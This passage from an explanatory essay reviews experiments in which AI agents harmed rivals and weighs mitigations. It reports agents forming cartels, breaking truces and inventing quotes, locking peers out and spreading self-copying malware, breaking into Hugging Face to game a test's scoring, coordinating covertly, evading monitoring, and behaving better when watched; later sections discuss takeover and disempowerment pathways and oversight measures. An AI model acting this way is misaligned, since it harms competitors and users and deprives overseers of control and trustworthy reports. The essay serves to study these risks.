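But the instrumental argument requires only an ordinary goal, such as making money. Nobody told Opus 4.6 to send competitors to expensive suppliers or Opus 5 to become a wholesaler. Soltes and Jung also found misconduct when they asked agents to maximize profit but didn't tell them to break any rules.

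The exact wording of the goal could still matter a great deal. TechRepublic describes the Arena agents' mission as making more money than the other models. This relative goal gives an agent more reason to harm its competitors than a goal of building a large balance would. Researchers could separate the effects of the two goals by scoring some agents on rank and others on money alone.

The instruction can't explain why GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel while Fable 5 kept proposing them in the same game, so their training must also have mattered. An explicit prohibition may also help. TechRepublic reports that in another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the most extreme behaviour in all the models tested.

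### Whether the agents thought it was real

The agents often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model might treat the Arena as a game in which a broken promise hurts nobody, yet keep its promises outside it, just as people can bluff at poker and still be honest at work.

The company's co-founder accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation, but doesn't think this makes the results irrelevant. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that today's models can do so reliably. A model that mistook a real business for a test might treat real competitors the way it treated the simulated ones.

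A model could also behave better because it knows it is being tested. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it considered collusion wrong. The two would look equally honest in a count of cartels, but we should expect Opus 4.8 to be more likely to collude if it believed nobody was watching.

Fable 5 also did not treat everything in the simulation as harmless. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the acts that were easiest to detect, rather than those that would do the most harm. If so, hidden constraints on competitors are a greater worry than open attacks.

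The setting may also explain why tests of the same model give different results. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, the Arena results showed Opus 5 breaking truces and inventing quotes. A model may have less to gain from deception in a standard safety audit than in a year of competing for customers.

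Tests with real businesses would avoid some of these problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each AI model invents its own businesses and tries to earn more from real customers than the other models. The early businesses include Santa Picked Up, which had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales and lost $503. At that scale, an agent would probably gain more by finding another customer than by hindering a competitor.

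## What AI agents have done to one another on shared computers and in games

The agents in the vending machine games ran businesses, so they could have copied their schemes from stories about ruthless business owners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents had less to imitate. Three agents each had a routine programming job and at first didn't know that the others existed, but they were soon sabotaging one another's work.

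### Three agents and one program

The three agents were instances of the same Claude model. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. A fourth virtual machine ran a program written in Python. The researchers told one agent to move this program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. They watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

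The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could finish its job. An agent that installed its Rust version might later find the Go version running instead. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, although the other agents were only following their own instructions.

The agents then defended their own versions of the program and attacked the others. Some wrote programs that kept shutting down competing versions, some disabled other agents' accounts, and some disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself. An instance of Mythos Preview considered taking away the other agents' administrator rights. It called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the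 program unusable.

Nobody had told the agents to compete, but each had a lot to gain from stopping the others. If an agent's result is the share of time its version runs, and each version runs a third of the time while the fight continues, stopping both rivals would raise that result from 1/3 to 1. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so stopping a rival took little effort, and they faced no penalty for it.

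### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorts the episodes by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on how to settle the conflict. Some episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
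| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by force first and a truce later |
| Mythos 5 | 98 per cent in a truce, in some cases after a lockout |

For Mythos 5, 98 per cent is about 118 of the 120 episodes. A result that high would be unlikely if the true rate in this setting were below about 94 per cent.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained what the conflict was about and asked for a person to intervene. An instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

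But the truce figure includes episodes in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. It therefore measures how the fights ended and is a poor guide to how much damage the agents did before that. A company locked out of its servers for a morning would lose business even if the agent later restored its access.

The truces also don't show that Mythos 5 is cautious in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and did so somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In some cases, evidence from inside the neural network indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping.

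### Why a lockout is a constraint

Taking away an agent's administrator rights constrains the agent without eliminating it. The agent keeps running on its own machine and can still write and test its Go version, but can no longer install it on the shared machine.

Locking the agent's account altogether is closer to elimination. The agent still exists and can work on its own machine, so overall it is only constrained. But if the contested area is the shared machine, the agent can do nothing there until the lockout ends.

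Both acts fail the no-economic-sense test because they benefit the attacker only by restricting what the other agents can do. Making the Rust version faster would pass, because a faster program is useful even if no one is trying to replace it.

The lockouts were also easy to reverse once an agent learned that a supposed saboteur merely had different instructions.

### A contest instead of a fight

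In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a "bake-off", comparing the program's performance in each language and keeping the version that won. An agent working on the Rust version expected Rust to win and looked for performance measures the others would accept as neutral. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

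A bake-off can settle the dispute without the damage of a fight, like the lottery in Powell's argument about indivisible stakes. Suppose the Rust agent has an 80 per cent chance of winning the bake-off and each of the others has 10 per cent. If a program that keeps changing language is useless to everyone, even a 10 per cent chance is better than continuing to fight. But an agent that could permanently lock out the others would be certain to finish its job, so if it cared only about the job, it should prefer the lockout to any contest.

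The episodes in which an agent reversed a lockout are therefore especially informative. An agent that had secured the machine and then gave it back seems to have given up a position from which it could finish its job. It may have cared about the other agents' users, or expected people to disapprove. Either motive would limit how far it would go to constrain a rival, as premises 4 and 5 of the argument allow. Alternatively, the lockout may have been insecure. If the agent expected to lose control again, it gave up little by reversing the lockout.

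A truce between agents can also leave their users worse off. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users in a bake-off lost what they had asked for because of a deal they had no say in. The agents would have served their users better by stopping to ask which language the users wanted, and in many other episodes they did ask for human help. The delivery companies' agreement to divide the city was also bad for their customers.

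### Why some models settled and others did not

Anthropic suspects the difference depends partly on whether a model consistently considers other agents' goals and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating to carry out their instructions. An agent that realises its opponents have conflicting orders and bear it no ill will has a reason to talk to them.

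The other part of the explanation is autonomy. Developers want agents to get past obstacles without help, but also to recognise when an obstacle is a reason to stop and ask. An agent persistent enough to complete a long job can also keep fighting other agents over a server.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee peace, according to Anthropic, because more capable models can also use force more quickly. Mythos-class agents often locked out the others before reaching a peaceful solution. The results fit the explanation that Opus 4.6 fought because it failed to understand the other agents, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the agents at the start that the others have conflicting instructions. If Opus 4.6 then made peace as often as Mythos 5, the explanation would likely be right. If it kept attacking, something else would have to be the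 cause.

Training may also have made the agents quick to suspect hostility. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and cartels in the vending machine games partly to training meant to help it resist adversarial agents. An agent trained this way might mistake a misunderstanding for an attack, though nobody has shown that this happened in the programming experiment.

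Three copies of one model may agree to a truce more easily than three different models would. A truce needs every agent's consent. If each of three agents has a 0.8 probability of accepting, all three accept about 51 per cent of the time when they decide independently, and 80 per cent of the time when they are copies that always decide alike.

Other results from the same research suggest that copies do often make the same decisions. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave a branch of the code exactly the same name. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward. Similar agents can therefore all attack one another as easily as they can all cooperate, and Mythos 5's record with its own copies is a poor guide to how it would treat another company's agent.

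### How much this tells us about real organisations

The experiment shows that agents may constrain one another even when their instructions don't mention competition. The programming agents had no bank balance to maximise or ranking to win. This answers the objection that the vending machine games might have encouraged misconduct by instructing agents to "do whatever it takes".

The experiment doesn't show how often such fights will happen, because the researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave every agent administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't describe any particular case.

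The setting also resembles three departments of one company more than three competing companies. Departments may well share a server, and their managers may give their agents conflicting instructions. Competing companies would normally keep each other's agents off their servers, so an agent would have to break in before it could lock a rival out of its own systems, which takes skill and risks prosecution. The result applies more directly to systems that competitors share, such as the software that lets all the delivery companies into a warehouse.

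The agents lacked the ways that real organisations have to settle disputes, such as calling a manager, enforcing a contract or refusing to deal again with someone who cheated them. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Varying these conditions one at a time could show which of them prevents sabotage. An experiment could, for example, give only one agent administrator rights, or put a person on call who answered within ten minutes.

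### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

Agents can also block others' work without trying to. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system that could handle only limited traffic. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

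In an invented example of how this could happen, four agents share a queue that gives each of them free places in proportion to the number of requests it sends. If each sends one request a second, each gets 25 per cent of the places. If one agent raises its rate to 30 a second while the others stay at one, it gets 30 out of every 33 places, or about 91 per cent. Once all four have raised their rates to 30, each gets 25 per cent again, and the system spends much of its capacity turning requests away.

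Each agent in this example is only trying to get its own jobs through, so the harm to the others is a side effect, like the slowdown caused by the delivery agent's extra vans. In the lockouts, by contrast, the attacker benefited only from what the others could no longer do. The harm to the other agents may be just as great in both cases, since a flooded queue can stop their work as completely as a locked account.

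The result comes from a single run, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents would flood a real system. Many real services limit how many requests each user can send, which would remove most of the gain from asking 30 times a second. The run does show that the damage from an outage isn't, by itself, evidence of an attack.

An organisation can also suffer because it holds something an agent wants. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their apparent aim was to learn how the test was scored, according to an August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or to get the answers, according to Anderson. On either account, they broke in for the sake of a test result and had no reason to treat Hugging Face as a competitor.

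### Earlier games with learning agents

Researchers observed agents hindering one another years before language models could use a computer. Those agents learned by trial and error, without training on text such as business stories or news reports, so imitation of human writing can't explain their behavior.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents in a simple video game called Gathering. Each agent earned a point for every apple it collected, and the apples grew back after a delay. The agents could also fire a beam at each other. Hitting a rival earned no points, but two hits removed it from the game for a fixed time. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

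The size of the obstacle explains this pattern. Suppose hitting a rival takes 5 steps and removes it for 25. If apples are so plentiful that the agent can collect one on every step, aiming costs it 5 apples and gains it nothing. Now suppose only one apple grows every 5 steps and the two agents normally share them equally. Aiming costs the agent half an apple. While the rival is away, the agent collects 5 apples instead of 2.5, so it comes out 2 apples ahead. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

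The beam counts as a constraint because the rival returns and can keep playing. It is like the charging slots in the delivery example, which the agent has a reason to take from the other firm only when there is a queue for them.

Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks fired more often in Gathering. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more if both were close to the prey when it was caught, and larger networks led to more cooperation. The researchers' explanation was that aggression was the more complicated behaviour in Gathering, while teamwork was the more complicated one in Wolfpack. A more capable agent is better at whichever behaviour the game rewards, much as the more capable Claude models were quicker both to lock others out and to make peace.

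*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment between two teams. The hiders scored points while all of them stayed hidden, and the seekers scored when they could see any hider. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Both teams could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

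The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb in. After many more games, the hiders began locking the ramps in place during the preparation time, before they shut themselves in. When the seekers later found a way to ride on top of a box and drop into the shelter, the hiders locked the spare boxes as well. The seekers could still run about and search, but they could no longer move the ramps and boxes they had used to get in.

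The hiders learned to keep objects from the seekers without being programmed to, and only after the seekers had learned to use those objects. This suggests that the hiders were responding to a particular threat rather than showing a general habit of interfering.

These games are good evidence that agents can learn to constrain rivals because doing so is useful, but weak evidence that real organisations' agents will rely on it. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is always the other's loss, so premise 2, that the rival's activity lowers the system's result, is true by design, whereas a real competitor may also be a customer or supplier. The agents in Gathering couldn't trade apples, agree on separate halves of the field or complain to anyone, and the only downside of attacking was the time spent aiming. They also needed a great deal of practice before the behaviour appeared. A company's agent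 may get only one chance to decide what to do about a particular rival, so it would have to reason about the decision or draw on what it had learned elsewhere.

### Agents that work for different people

More recent experiments give language-model agents separate users and something to share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba on everyday tasks in four simulated environments. The agents had to share things such as a budget for computing power, a body of code or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

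Some agents overrode other users' requests or made claims about other people that they couldn't support. Overriding a request comes closest to constraining a rival, because one user's agent reduces what another user can get from the shared budget or order. But much of the trouble had a simpler cause. Teams stalled as they grew, and making agents read their messages before placing a food order rescued more of the failed orders than running the task again did. An agent that orders without reading its messages is careless, and it may ruin someone's order without gaining anything.

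*Worse Together* has the advantage of comparing separate agents with a single shared agent, which Anthropic's programming experiment did not do. The comparison shows that dividing the work among separate agents made the results worse, but not how much of the loss came from rivalry and how much from poor communication. It is also less useful for judging competing companies, which can't normally hand all their business to one agent. The users in the study were simulated and belonged to a group that had something to gain from cooperating.

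*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the AI startup Emergence ran seven identical simulated worlds for 16 days, each with different AI models in charge, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers.

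That vote is a clearer case of attempted elimination than anything in the vending machine games. But Barkley doesn't report that the voters expected to gain food, money or influence from removing the other agent, so it isn't good evidence that they did it for instrumental reasons. They may have believed a false accusation. The company also reported the results itself. Because the researchers introduced the shocks deliberately, the trial can't show how often agents would turn on one another in an ordinary workplace.

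The vote suggests another way to harm a rival that has access to the same group of agents. A delivery company's agent could falsely tell the agents that run a shared warehouse that another firm was stealing parcels, and they might ban the firm without anyone having to break into its software. The deception would work only if they acted on the accusation without checking it, as the agents in Emergence's simulation did.

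## How constraining rivals could become catastrophic, and what would limit it

The agents in these tests made one another lose simulated profits or a few hours of programming work. A real delivery company losing its charging slots would hurt its owners and customers but wouldn't threaten civilisation. Constraint could become a catastrophe in three steps. First, a system would gain control of something nearly everyone needs, such as computing power, electricity or transport. Competitors, auditors and regulators would then survive but lose the ability to contest its decisions. Finally, that loss would become too hard to reverse.

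### Whether disempowerment without killing is a catastrophe

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives, because they lack food, shelter or the freedom to form relationships. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

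People could suffer one of these losses without the others. If AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to us, we could live well and still have no say in most of what happened.

Bales mostly sets aside how bad each loss would be, but he quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for desirable development. Permanent incapacitation of everyone would meet that definition even if nobody died. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge, because it depends on what the AI systems did with the future and on who had been in charge before, since, as Bales notes, a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

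In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say it would be an existential catastrophe if people could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They think extinction could plausibly follow.

An AI system can become powerful without anyone else losing power, as in Tarsney's pizza example. Anyone who argues that the result would be catastrophic therefore has to show that the system would take power from others, either in gaining its own power or by using it. Constraining rivals is one way to take power from them.

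### The three steps

The first step could look like ordinary business success. Suppose the delivery agent buys the charging stations, takes over the warehouse entry software and starts selling route planning to other carriers, the hospitals and the city council. Its customers may get better service than before. Fable 5 planned something similar on a tiny scale when it tried to become a competitor's only supplier.

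In the second step, the council can still vote to suspend the system, but if it did, its hospitals would run out of medicine within days. The other carriers could complain, but they rent their depots from the company. An auditor could examine the system's decisions, but only with the help of another AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen to whole countries. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, as in some states that depend on oil revenue. Oversight boards and elections might continue, but officials would struggle to control the AI systems that carried out policy.

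In this account, companies hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to companies that do, so people can gradually lose control even if no AI system seeks power or weakens anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. An AI agent that constrained its rivals could speed up this loss by removing alternatives that people might have turned to.

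In the third step, the option to go back disappears. Suppose the delivery system overcharges the city by €10 million a year, and replacing it would cost €30 million. A council that looks four years ahead would save €10 million by switching now. But if experienced dispatchers retire and old depots close, the cost might rise to €45 million next year, and the same council would then lose €5 million by switching. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills once they foresee that AI will replace them, even before it can.

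The second step is the weakest. The vending machine games provide some evidence that agents will try the first step, and the third step follows fairly easily once nobody can contest the system's decisions. But a company that controls an essential input doesn't usually escape the government's control. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911 even though the company dominated American oil refining.

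Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the American government of 1911 depended on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a future government might not. That reply holds only if AI replaces people across most of the economy, which goes far beyond controlling one market. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while governments and companies still needed people, the second step would probably fail.

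Bales also argues that a system seeking control over people has to be strong enough to control them but weak enough to need their labour or fear their interference. He calls this the Goldilocks zone and isn't sure it exists. A system outside that zone could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they need.

### Whose goal the system serves

The owners may want this control themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who cite the report in *Law-Following AI* (2025), warn that AI agents in government might be much more willing to follow unlawful orders. If so, making AI agents more obedient would increase the danger that a small group seizes power.

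If the system is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, its owners have a reason to help stop it, if they notice in time. But owners who deliberately use a system to constrain rivals can also end up in this situation. Suppose the delivery company's owners use their agent to make every other carrier dependent on them, without knowing that the agent has learned to pursue market share. By the time they find out, they have weakened the competitors who could have taken over the deliveries.

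Each measure below targets one or more of the five premises: (1) the system chooses actions by their expected effect, (2) the rival's activity worsens the system's result, (3) the system can constrain the rival, (4) the system would gain more than it lost by doing so, and (5) nothing in its goals or limits rules this out.

### Other powerful agents

An agent that attacks one rival may have to face several. Bales argues that if no AI system has a decisive strategic advantage, people could ally with some systems against others, and even weaker AI under human control could narrow the gap. This mainly affects premise 4, because an agent that expects such an alliance has more to lose by attacking.

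Suppose four systems hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the computing power in a region, and the side with more computing power in any fight wins everything. The three weaker systems together hold 60 per cent, so they can stop the strongest, but the strongest needs only one ally to win. If winners divide the gains in proportion to their computing power, the smallest system gets 25 per cent by joining the other two and about 27 per cent by joining the strongest.

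The smallest system should still hesitate, because once the two middle systems were gone, nothing would stop the strongest from taking back the 27 per cent. This commitment problem protects the balance here. If the three weaker systems won instead, the smallest could still join the system with 20 per cent to hold off the one with 25 per cent.

The balance fails if each system leaves the fighting to the others, or if they all collude. Anderson gives recent examples of agents cooperating when they were supposed to work independently. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and shared exploits. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. The UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

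Four rival companies might also run copies of the same model, which could all make the same mistake. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring AI systems with models from a different family. Even a stable balance among AI systems may not help people much, since the systems could agree among themselves and leave people out.

Trade might make an attack less attractive, but its effect depends on how many trading partners there are. Bales cites 2008 research finding that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries could make war more likely because each partner mattered less. If AI systems behaved similarly, adding more of them would bring more potential allies but also make each one easier to replace.

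### Competition law

Competition law also targets premise 4. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans monopolising a market or attempting to. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position. A company with little market power can therefore legally do a good deal to hinder a rival, as long as it acts alone and breaks no other law.

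Intent matters most in American cases of attempted monopolisation, where a court must find that the company specifically intended to monopolise the market. Under EU law, conduct can be an abuse without proof of intent, although such proof may strengthen the case.

It isn't obvious what intent means when an AI agent made the plan. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to take actions that further some end and avoid actions that would frustrate it. A court could look for that in an agent's records without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Fable 5's note about making a competitor dependent on it would be useful evidence. But if developers trained agents not to write such notes, the agents might still make the same plans without explaining them.

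Someone also has to be liable. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the company's control, so a company can't escape liability by blaming its software. American law often holds employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would extend this to AI agents. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so a court would first have to decide that the agent's behaviour was wrongful.

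Recent US state laws specifically address pricing algorithms. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, as well as coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. A 2025 New York law restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

These laws fit a group of companies that use one pricing tool, but they are less useful against an agent that books up chargers or gives a rival bad advice. If real companies formed cartels by email, as agents did in the vending machine games, that would be ordinary price fixing. But if separate agents kept prices high by watching one another, without agreement or contact, American and EU cartel law would usually not apply.

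Enforcement may also come too late, or the fines may be too small to deter a company. Suppose the delivery company has a dominant position and, by occupying all the chargers, gains €7,000 a month after paying for the bookings. Over the three years a case might take, it gains €252,000. The EU limits fines to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a company with sales of €10 million could be fined at most €1 million. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €200,000, which is less than the company gains and so isn't enough to deter it. Lawsuits by the other carriers could make up the difference if they could afford to sue.

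By the second step towards catastrophe, even a large fine might not help, because a regulator can't credibly threaten to ruin a company whose system delivers the city's food.

### Permissions and human approval

Owners can limit what their agent can do. If the delivery agent can plan routes but can't sign contracts, book chargers or email competitors, it has fewer ways to constrain competitors. Such limits make premise 3 less likely to hold, and they work whatever goal the agent has learned, so nobody has to predict it.

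Requiring a person to approve important actions has a similar effect, but only if the person can see what the actions add up to. Someone who would be suspicious of a request to book all 40 chargers for a month might approve 40 separate requests to book one. Anderson describes a hacking group that split up its requests this way in 2025 to get Claude to carry out a spying campaign. One instance of Claude divided the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other instances, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't catch it at first.

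Approval also takes time. If an agent makes 600 requests a day and a person spends a minute on each, checking them takes ten hours. The owners could review only the largest requests, but many small ones can together do as much damage. Owners who want to weaken their competitors could also approve requests that would do so.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such laws to be mostly a stopgap. The more it costs a company to keep people involved, the more it gains by evading the rule. A country that enforces the rule may also fall behind one that doesn't. The same pressure works against limiting an AI agent's permissions, because an agent that can do more without asking is usually worth more to its owner.

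### Bounded goals and asking for instructions

A bounded goal weakens premises 2 and 4, because an agent that is already almost certain to succeed gains little by constraining anyone. Bales thinks that systems with goals of limited size and duration would rarely have reason to control civilisation, because they would need few resources and people would seldom threaten their goals.

Many agents with small goals can still exhaust a resource together. Suppose a city has 1,000 hours of charging available each night, and each agent needs only 10. A hundred agents would use it all, leaving none for an ambulance, even though no agent wanted to exclude anybody. Bales compares this to locusts, each of which eats very little. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical world full of narrow AI systems that compete for people's money and attention and that nobody can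 remove.

Bales considers another possibility, in which several systems with modest goals sign a binding contract to seize control together and use it to advance all their goals. If seizing control were easy enough, this might be the simplest way for each system to achieve its own. He notes that this scenario requires strong assumptions about how powerful the systems are and how well they can coordinate.

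Developers can also train agents to stop and ask for instructions when their task conflicts with someone else's. Some of the programming agents did this after they had stopped fighting. Such training weakens premise 5 because the agents don't fight while they wait for a person to decide. If one company's departments have given their agents conflicting orders, a manager can resolve the conflict in minutes.

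Competing companies have no common manager, so if the delivery agent asks its owners whether to take the other firm's charging slots, they may tell it to go ahead. The agent also has to recognise the conflict, which the earlier Claude models often failed to do. Anderson sees a difficult trade-off in training. Developers want agents that others can't exploit, but teaching an agent to resist its opponents may also tie it more closely to its current goal and make it harder to correct.

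### Penalties for changing what is achievable

Attainable utility preservation is a method that makes an agent lose reward when it changes what it could achieve. Alexander Turner developed it in the research behind *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The agent has a main task and several auxiliary goals, which can be random. In one version, its reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

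R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The sum covers all *n* auxiliary goals. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅) is how well it could do after doing nothing. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes gaining abilities as much as losing them.

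Suppose the delivery agent has two auxiliary goals: reaching as many districts as possible overnight and having as many charged vans as possible by morning. Booking every charger would raise the first from 50 to 80 and the second from 40 to 60. If λ is €200, the penalty is €100 × (30 + 20), or €5,000. That is more than the €4,000 the booking was worth, so the agent doesn't make it. Better maintenance, which was worth €7,000, might raise each figure by 5, for a penalty of €1,000, so the agent still does it.

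The method therefore targets premise 4 by making the penalty for some constraints larger than the agent's gain from them. It works here because the booking also increases the agent's own options. Sending the other firm a false rumour might do great harm without changing what the agent itself could achieve, and the penalty would then be zero.

A penalty for reducing what others can achieve would cover the rumour, but designers would have to decide what to measure. If they measured the other firm's profit, they would also penalise the agent for running a better service. They could instead measure how many districts the other firm could reach. Booking the chargers would reduce that number, but running more punctual vans wouldn't. The agent would then need a reasonably accurate model of the other firm, which might have reasons to exaggerate its losses.

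Turner first tested attainable utility preservation in small grid worlds, and later in the dissertation applied it to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The agents avoided side effects and still did well at their tasks, with little extra computation. Another chapter models the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its real goal only after a delay, so the AI does best by staying able to pursue many goals.

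None of these experiments involved companies competing for customers, and Turner doesn't claim to have found a reliable way to prevent AI from seeking power. λ must also be chosen carefully, because the agent ignores it if it is too small and does almost nothing if it is too large. An owner who wants to beat the competition has a reason to set λ to zero.

### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when their owners tell them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and obey the law only when doing so is advantageous. They argue that if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

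A henchman and a law-following agent act differently when they are unlikely to be caught. With the earlier 40 per cent chance of paying €200,000 in damages, a henchman wouldn't break into the other firm's dispatch software. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected damages are €10,000, less than the €30,000 gain, and the henchman breaks in. A law-following agent refuses in both cases, because the proposal targets premise 5 and doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

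This would also restrain owners who wanted to seize power, which obedience alone would not. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They suggest requiring anyone who wants to use an AI agent there to show first that it follows the law. The law would impose duties on the agent without giving it rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a possible model for this in Spanish law.

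It is less clear how far the proposal would protect competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to constitutional law, basic tort law and the central parts of criminal law, and they are unsure whether to require law-following agents in ordinary business. Agents would probably have to obey a ban on hacking, but they might not have to obey the rules on exclusive contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take, which matters in competition law because lawyers often disagree about whether a practice is legal. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't try to present a consensus.

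Developers would also have to make the training work. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to join a cartel because it thought the simulation might punish it, and a model that reasons this way might collude when it expects no punishment.

Even a law-abiding agent could do a lot to constrain its rivals. If the station operator allows unlimited reservations and the delivery company isn't dominant, booking every charger may be legal. The city could ban this, but the agent could lawfully lobby against the ban. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and to draft those laws.
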